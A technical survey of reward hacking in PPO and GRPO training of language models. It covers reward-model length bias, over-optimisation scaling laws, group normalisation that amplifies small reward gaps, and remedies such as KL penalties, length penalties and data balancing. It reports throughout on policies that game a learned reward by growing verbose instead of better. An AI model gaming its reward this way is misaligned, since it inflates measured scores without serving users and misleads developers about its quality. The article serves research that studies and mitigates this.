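# Reward hacking in PPO and GRPO: verbosity, repetition, penalties, prompt randomisation and reward model audits

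## How a policy is trained against a reward

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without improving what the designers wanted it to measure. Language models are prone to it because of how they are trained. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Most current systems then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is a substitute for good judgement, and where the two disagree, training still favours the answers that score higher. The usual symptoms are answers that run long, repeat themselves, or pick up stylistic tics.

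The model being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for any rule that chooses actions. Here the actions are tokens, the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time. A *rollout* is one answer sampled from the policy during training. The two algorithms that matter most here for turning scored rollouts into updates to the policy are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024. Both need a reward, and the classic way to get one is to ask people which answers they prefer.

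### From comparisons to a score

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, such as "Write a story about a wise frog". A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the rankings contain a good deal of noise.

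Turning pairs into scores takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give the form that language-model work uses:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The probability of choosing an answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of zero, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance with a gap of one and an 88% chance with a gap of two.

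The *reward model* is the network that computes $r$. OpenAI made one by taking a fine-tuned language model, removing the last layer (which outputs next-token probabilities) and training the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. For each pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred story scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. In the second case, the gradient pushes the two scores toward reversing their order. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary.

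This loss doesn't include the contractor's reasons for preferring an answer, so any property that correlates with winning in the data will help the network predict the winner, whether or not it made the answer better. A property that changes an answer's reward but not its quality is a *spurious feature*, and answer length is the most common example.

### The PPO update

The policy gets the frog prompt and samples a story. The reward model takes the finished text and returns one number, say 1.4. To use that number, the training software has to determine whether 1.4 is a good score, and for which tokens.

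PPO answers with a second network, the value network, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. If it predicted 0.9 just before the end, the story did 0.5 better than expected. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ is this kind of surprise, credited to token $t$. The usual recipe, generalized advantage estimation, passes surprises back to earlier tokens:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

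where $s_t$ is the text so far, $V$ is the value network's prediction, $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how far back the credit reaches.

A naive update would raise the probability of every token with a positive advantage, as far as it would go. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put a limit on that. Their objective, which training maximises, is

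$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})}$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $o_t$ is the $t$-th token of the rollout, and $o_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current weights, and $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the probability under the weights that produced the rollout. $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over sampled tokens. The clip function limits the ratio $\rho_t$ to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2.

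Suppose a token had probability 0.10 under the old policy and has a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the limit one-sided. If an earlier step on the same batch lowered a good token's probability, the unclipped term is smaller, so the full gradient still pushes the probability back up. Schulman and colleagues developed this method on games and simulated robots. On seven robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty.

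Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy of a moment ago. A thousand small steps can still go a long way, so language-model training traditionally adds a charge for total distance travelled, the *KL penalty*. In PPO it sits inside the reward, token by token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that introduced GRPO, writes it as

$$r_t = r_\varphi(x,o_{\le t}) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})}$$

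where $r_\varphi$ is the reward model's score (usually non-zero only at the last token), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the fine-tuned model that training started from, and $\beta$ is the price. Averaged over rollouts, the summed log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

The optimal policy for this penalised problem is $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the reference model's distribution reweighted toward high-scoring answers. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the probability concentrates on the top-scoring answers alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the usual argument for keeping $\beta$ above zero. The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training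 data, and without it the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

### GRPO and the missing value network

The value network is expensive. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has a hard job, since the only real score arrives at the final token. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

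$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big)\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, "std" is the group's standard deviation, $|o_i|$ is the rollout's length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$ of rollout $i$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and their sampled groups. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The KL penalty has moved out of the reward and into the objective, where DeepSeek estimates it at each token as $u-\log u-1$, with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, a quantity that is never negative. (The division by $|o_i|$ looks innocent and has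 side effects on answer length.)

DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question and $\beta=0.04$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often take far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt. GRPO saves memory because it keeps the policy and the reference model but drops PPO's value model.

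Group normalisation can amplify a small flaw in the reward. If four rollouts score 0, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.58 three times and +1.73. If a reward model scores four equally good frog stories 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, with the extra tenth for an irrelevant flourish, the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so the flourish is reinforced as strongly as a correct answer among wrong ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that advantage normalisation, which is common in reinforcement learning, is usually done over a whole batch. There, a tenth of a point would stay small next to the larger gaps on other prompts.

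### Learned and verifiable rewards

A *verifiable reward* comes from a check, such as comparing a final answer with a known one or running a program's tests, instead of from a neural network. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a mathematical answer equivalent to the known one and −1 for anything else. Its developers used this rule instead of a reward model because reward models are prone to hacking. They also rewrote the problems so that every answer was an integer, to avoid errors in parsing formulas.

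When a rule checks the answers, many recent recipes also drop the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty was meant to keep the policy where the reward model was accurate, and that a rule is not limited to such a region. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory used by the reference model. *DAPO* adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) still follows this practice, using DAPO by default with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL term.

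Other results favour keeping the penalty. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, a small penalty that decayed to zero by step 80 gave about 2% better accuracy than no penalty. The run without it lost most of the variety in its outputs within 40 steps, and its accuracy stalled. For machine translation, *Translation with Thought* (2026) found that setting $\beta$ to zero made outputs significantly shorter and less informative, and that values of 0.001 to 0.005 worked best. Each comparison covers only one task. The *ReToolSQL* benefit also seems to come from keeping rollouts varied rather than from guarding a reward model, so the original argument for dropping the penalty may be sound within its scope but overlook this other benefit.

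The cause of longer answers also depends on the type of reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. Under a learned reward, the policy exploits the reward model's bias toward verbosity, which is plain reward hacking. Under a verifiable reward there is no such bias, and length grows because the policy uses many more reasoning tokens for a marginally better chance of being right. This is closer to waste, since the extra text may improve accuracy a little, and retraining a reward model can't fix it because there isn't one.

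### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how bad the results get when training continues against a learned reward. It used models of the GPT-3 generation. Having people grade every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward, in place of true human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy with PPO against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

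The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off, and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly that gain declines. Both differ between the two methods. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning, so a smaller $b$ means a later peak. Larger proxies had smaller $b$. More preference data also helped, though with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size had little effect on where the peak fell.

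Noise in the proxy alone can't explain the downturn. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though the gold score would rise by less. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the policy's drift outside the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. A feature that tracked quality inside that range stops tracking it outside, but the proxy keeps rewarding it. They class over-optimisation as a special case of reward hacking. It is a more severe case because quality drops, whereas reward hacking in general only requires that quality fails to improve.

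They also found that, at any given distance from the starting policy, the standard KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. They warn that this could depend heavily on their training settings, but if the result holds, the penalty limits how far a policy optimises a flawed score and does not make the score more accurate.

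One thing the 2022 experiments left untidy was how much extra preference data buys. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model of the problem they prove a ceiling on the gain in gold reward, $\Delta$:

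$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $s$ is the spread of gold rewards among possible answers, $K$ is the KL distance the policy may travel, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller binds. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, the data has nothing more to give, and further optimisation risks working on the proxy's errors.

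The measurements match this shape. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, against 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for a straight line. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model, and they leave full policy training and human judges to future work. If the ceiling also applies in those settings, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 10% with $p$ set to 1.

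## How policies learn verbosity from a reward model

A policy can lengthen an answer just by delaying the token that ends it, so length is easy to exploit. *ODIN* (2024), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, calls verbosity the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice and attributes it largely to human raters, who tend to prefer longer answers. The reward model learns this preference from the raters' choices, and the policy learns it from the reward model. The preference can get stronger at each step.

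### From preference data to reward model

Singhal and colleagues measured each of these steps in 2023. They used Llama-7B, a model now several generations old, so their figures are history and not a guide to current systems. They worked with three sets of preference pairs:

- WebGPT holds 19,600 human judgements of long answers to open questions.
- Stack holds 100,000 pairs of technical answers from StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
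- RLCD holds 40,000 synthetic pairs of chat replies. A language model wrote both replies, with instructions to be unhelpful in the rejected one.

The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. With no length bias, the figure would be 50%.

The reward models relied on length much more than those percentages suggest. Across sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT's reward model had the strongest correlation even though its data had the mildest length imbalance. The Stack and RLCD models picked the preferred answer in 70% and 80% of held-out pairs, but the WebGPT model did so in only 61.5%, about six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

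To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the preferred and rejected scores on every training pair over several epochs. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model never learned to tell the two answers apart. Where the gap was large, the model usually gave the longer answer the higher score, whether or not it was the preferred one. They argue that reward models have difficulty learning deeper features from such data and instead learn from a small set of easy pairs that can be ranked by length.

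If so, balancing the data by length should help only partly, and that is what the researchers found. They removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length gap. On WebGPT the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Whether PPO makes answers longer depends on the reward model. In a side experiment, the same team trained a reward model on preferences for harmless answers. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, perhaps because short refusals are usually harmless, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. Some newer reward models also give verbose answers lower scores.

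### Why a faint preference is enough

Suppose a policy samples four equally good answers to one prompt, of 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens. The reward model gives each one 3 points plus 0.002 per token. The rewards average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.224. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The table also shows a reward model that adds a hundredth as much per token.

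| Tokens | Reward, 0.002 per token | Distance from average | GRPO advantage | Reward, 0.00002 per token | Distance from average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.4 | −0.3 | −1.34 | 3.004 | −0.003 | −1.34 |
| 300 | 3.6 | −0.1 | −0.45 | 3.006 | −0.001 | −0.45 |
| 400 | 3.8 | +0.1 | +0.45 | 3.008 | +0.001 | +0.45 |
| 500 | 4.0 | +0.3 | +1.34 | 3.010 | +0.003 | +1.34 |

The advantages are identical. If the reward is $a + bL_i$ for an answer of length $L_i$, then

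$$\hat A_i=\frac{b\,(L_i-\bar L)}{|b|\,\sigma_L}=\text{sign}(b)\,\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\sigma_L}$$

where $\bar L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group. The size of $b$ cancels and only its sign is left. With two rollouts per prompt this is plainer still: the higher-scoring one gets +1 and the other −1, whatever the gap. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) gives the formal version, in which GRPO's preference between two answers ignores the absolute values of their rewards.

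Every token in an answer, including the one that ends it, receives that answer's advantage. In the example, training therefore makes the policy less likely to stop at 200 tokens and more likely to continue to 500. *Cliff* (2026) derives that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct rollouts are longer than the incorrect ones. A reward model can create the same correlation between length and reward by scoring longer answers higher even when they are no better.

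The cancellation is exact only when the answers differ in length alone. If quality also varied within the group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and no relation to length, length would add 0.55 to the longest answer's advantage at the steeper slope but only 0.006 at the shallower one. A weak length bias therefore affects training mainly on prompts where the rollouts are about equally good.

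Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the cancellation in training runs, though on agent tasks and with a different small reward. The agents did household chores in a text-based simulator and earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, their rewards differed mostly because of the bonus. At all three bonus weights Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), the amplified advantages reached between 7 and 9, and the agents' success rate ended at 1% or lower. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to that of agents trained without the bonus.

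Those advantages are larger than 1.34 because Wang's software normalised over pools of up to 200 steps. As a group's rewards get closer together, the ratio of the advantage to the reward gap behind it grows without limit, though no advantage in a group of four can exceed $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which proposes normalising over the whole batch instead of each group, therefore overstates the problem when it describes the advantage as exploding. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the same effect in image generation "illusory advantage".

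The effect also shows up in ordinary chat training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO against a reward model, with and without the division. Dropping the division raised a length-corrected win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The paper attributes the chat result to noise in the scores, which the division magnifies when a group's answers are close in quality. The division would magnify a length bias in the same way, but this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from length.

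### How PPO differs

PPO compares the reward with the value network's prediction, and the formula in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) doesn't divide the difference by anything. If the value network predicts 3.7 at the start of the steeper example, the longest answer's reward is 0.3 above the prediction. In the shallower example, the prediction would be 3.007 and the longest answer's reward would be only 0.003 above it. The incentive to write longer answers is then a hundred times weaker, so differences in quality on other prompts can easily outweigh it.

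The KL penalty also matters, because PPO subtracts it from the reward in the same units. If $\beta=0.04$, the value Singhal and colleagues used, and the reference model is equally likely to produce the 200-token and the 500-token answer, the optimal policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. It would favour the longer answer by a factor of $e^{15}$, roughly three million, at the steeper slope and by a factor of 1.16 at the shallower one. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, but the comparison shows that a KL penalty can contain a weak length bias under PPO. GRPO rescales the reward term but not the KL term, so a weak bias favours longer answers as much as a strong one does, while the KL penalty stays the same.

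The contrast between PPO and GRPO is less clear in practice, because many versions of PPO also normalise rewards or advantages. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents an optional step called whitening, which divides rewards by their standard deviation across a minibatch. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the PPO implementation in TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used, whitens advantages. A minibatch mixes many prompts, so whitening would magnify a small length bias only if length were the main thing that varied across all of them. The number of prompts that share a standard deviation therefore matters more than the choice between PPO and GRPO.

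### What PPO gained besides length

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with PPO against their three reward models. The average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward also rose in all three cases, and they asked how much of that rise came from length.

To separate the two, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. They then averaged those differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82, of which the non-length gain was 0.02, or 2%. The non-length share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

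The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because answers on WebGPT and Stack had grown so much that few bins held answers from both before and after training. The researchers repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as high, which kept the lengths closer together. The non-length share on WebGPT was then 15%, still a small part of the gain. The non-length share was high on Stack because answers there started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

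The next experiment replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, $1-|L/L^*-1|$, where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L^*$ is the target length. An LLM judge, a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with those of the model before PPO. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. It won 64% against 63% on RLCD, and 59% against 58% on Stack. By this panel's judgement, PPO with length as the only reward improved the answers about as much as PPO with a reward model.

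Other runs contradict the idea that the judge simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary PPO. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Length-only PPO with no KL penalty gave 167 tokens and 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevents padding such as repetition, which is unlikely under the original model. They think the policy then has to reach the target length with more descriptive text, which the judge prefers.

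### What shortened the answers, and at what cost

The same study tried seven remedies. Four of them changed PPO:

- *Higher KL penalty*: $\beta$ rose from 0.04 to 0.12.
- *Reward scaling*: the software standardised rewards using running averages over recent batches.
- *Omitting long answers*: the software replaced rollouts above a length limit with others from the batch.
- *Length penalty*: the reward became $R+(1-L/N)\,\sigma$, where $N$ was roughly the original model's average length and $\sigma$ a running standard deviation of the reward. An answer of twice that length lost one standard deviation.

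The other three changed the reward model's training data. One was the length balancing described above. Another, random pairing, added pairs in which a rejected answer is preferred to an answer to a different question, so that the preference depends on relevance. The third kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

Each cell in the table gives the average number of tokens and the simulated win rate against standard PPO.

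| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Higher KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Omitting long answers | 127, 48% | did not converge | did not converge |
| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 72, 44% |
| Length-balanced data | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
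| Random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

All the PPO changes that converged ended with a lower reward than standard PPO, and all of them still produced longer answers than the original model. In the failed runs the reward did not rise, which suggests that these policies had few ways to raise it other than writing longer answers. The loss in judged quality was sometimes tiny. With reward scaling on WebGPT, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons with the longer answers, so the extra 100 or so tokens added almost nothing to judged quality, even though the judge may favour length.

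The best result came from balancing the data pairs on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter answers than the original model and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. The same method lost to standard PPO on RLCD, and none of the seven methods worked on all three datasets.

### The same reward pressure under GRPO

Li and colleagues reported a more recent case in March 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 400 steps, with thinking mode off and no length penalty, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a reference answer's score from each rollout's score and passed the difference through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. However, the sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, and GRPO widens small gaps again when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

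On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests with an LLM judge, Qwen3-8B's answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens and its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Li and colleagues attribute the growth to length bias in the reward model. The growth is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, and they did not report how strongly the reward model's scores correlate with length.

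A second team, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), saw much less growth with the same reward model. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, they trained Qwen3-4B without dividing by the standard deviation, and its outputs grew by 11%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. Comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of omitting the division, because the second team also used different prompts and a related algorithm called GSPO, and their token counts include the model's thinking.

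### Whether the longer answers were better

Longer answers are often better because they can cover more cases and explain more, so a judge who prefers them may be right. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what a judge responds to into desirability and the amount of information. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, while the amount of information does depend on it.

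Length-controlled evaluation tries to remove the part of a win rate that runs through length. The best-known version applies to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{L_m-L_b}{\text{std}(L_m-L_b)}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

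Here $m$ is the model, $b$ the baseline, and $L_m$ and $L_b$ the lengths of their answers. The $\theta$ terms represent overall strength, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how much a length gap influences the judge. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$, which affects some models more than others. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting the length term to zero after fitting and averaging the predicted probabilities gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were the same length.

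The length correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this rise is moderate (p = 0.07). If people valued the extra length as much as the judge did, the correction should have lowered this correlation.

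GRPO's effect on length-controlled scores is mixed. Li and colleagues report length-controlled AlpacaEval scores alongside uncorrected Arena-Hard-Auto scores. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose slightly, from 50.2 to 53.5, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 40.1 to 33.9 even though its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose by 19 points. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole discrepancy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* allows a cleaner comparison because it reports both measures on AlpacaEval. Standard GRPO raised the ordinary win rate by 24.4 points and the length-controlled win rate by 16.8, so most of the improvement remained after correcting for length.

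However, the correction removes the value of useful extra information along with the judge's bias towards padding, because both affect the score through length. A more direct test is to train for shorter answers and see whether quality drops. Li and colleagues did this by rescaling the reward according to length. Qwen3-8B then scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with 1,178 tokens, slightly higher than the unpenalised run, which used twice as many.

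Weng and colleagues gave a bonus to the shorter answers among those with above-average rewards. Outputs shrank by about 32% on both models, which achieved 102% and 98% of the average quality gain from unpenalised training. On Qwen3-4B, outputs became shorter than before any reinforcement learning, so at least in these tests the added length was unnecessary.

Their averages also obscure a loss mostly unrelated to length control. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, unpenalised training lowered the score of the larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 53.0 to 40.1. Its creative-writing score from an LLM judge rose from 47.5 to 80.6 over the same training.

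## How the GRPO loss itself changes answer length

Answer length can change during training even when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. One cause is loss aggregation, the rule for averaging per-token losses over rollouts of different lengths. The original GRPO rule divides each rollout's total loss by its length, which gives each token less weight in a long answer than in a short one.

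### One group under three averaging rules

Suppose a policy samples four answers to a maths question. Two are correct and two are wrong, and each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 400. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one.

The original GRPO rule averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the four answers. *DAPO* averages it over all the tokens in the group at once, here 1,000. *Dr. GRPO* (short for "GRPO Done Right"), proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of the number of tokens. It also does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the advantages here are +0.5 and −0.5. The table gives the weight of each token, with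 Dr. GRPO's constant set to 500.

| Answer | Original GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.001 | +0.00025 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.000625 | +0.001 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.001 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.000625 | −0.001 | −0.00025 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because multiplying the whole column by a constant acts like changing the learning rate. Under the original rule, each token of the short correct answer is reinforced four times as strongly as each token of the long correct one, and each token of the long wrong answer is penalised a quarter as strongly as each token of the short wrong one. DAPO and Dr. GRPO give tokens in short and long answers the same weight within a group. DAPO's divisor grows with the group's total length, though, so each token counts for less on prompts that produce long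 answers.

Adding up the weights over whole answers seems to reverse the verdict. Each answer then totals 0.25 under the original rule, whereas under DAPO the long answers total 0.4 and the short ones 0.1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accordingly describes token averaging as letting long sequences dominate the batch loss. That is true of the loss, but it doesn't mean that training prefers long answers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if every token in answer $i$ has weight $w_i$, the gradient at the start of an update (leaving out the KL penalty) is

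$$\sum_i w_i\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,o_{i,<t})=\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)$$

The per-token weight therefore also determines how strongly the loss pushes the whole answer's probability up or down. DAPO pushes the probabilities of both correct answers up equally strongly, and those of both wrong answers down equally strongly.

In a toy calculation of the effect on length, the four answers are the only ones the policy can give, and each starts with a probability of 25%. One update adds 40 times each answer's weight to its log-probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Under the original rule, the average length of correct answers falls from 250 tokens to 244, and that of wrong answers rises from 250 to 256. The overall average stays at about 250. Under DAPO and Dr. GRPO, all three averages stay at exactly 250.

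The original GRPO rule makes correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer, so descriptions that give it a single direction are incomplete. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, suggests that the rule may favour brevity because short correct answers get larger updates and long wrong answers get too little punishment. The second reason, however, favours longer answers. *λ-GRPO* (2025), which lets the model learn how much weight to put on length, describes settings above zero as favouring longer responses. Extra weight on long answers favours the correct ones, but it also suppresses the wrong ones more strongly.

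### What happened when the length divisor went

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, using questions from the MATH dataset and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO but grew less under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's. On a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, length also rose alongside accuracy under GRPO and grew less under Dr. GRPO.

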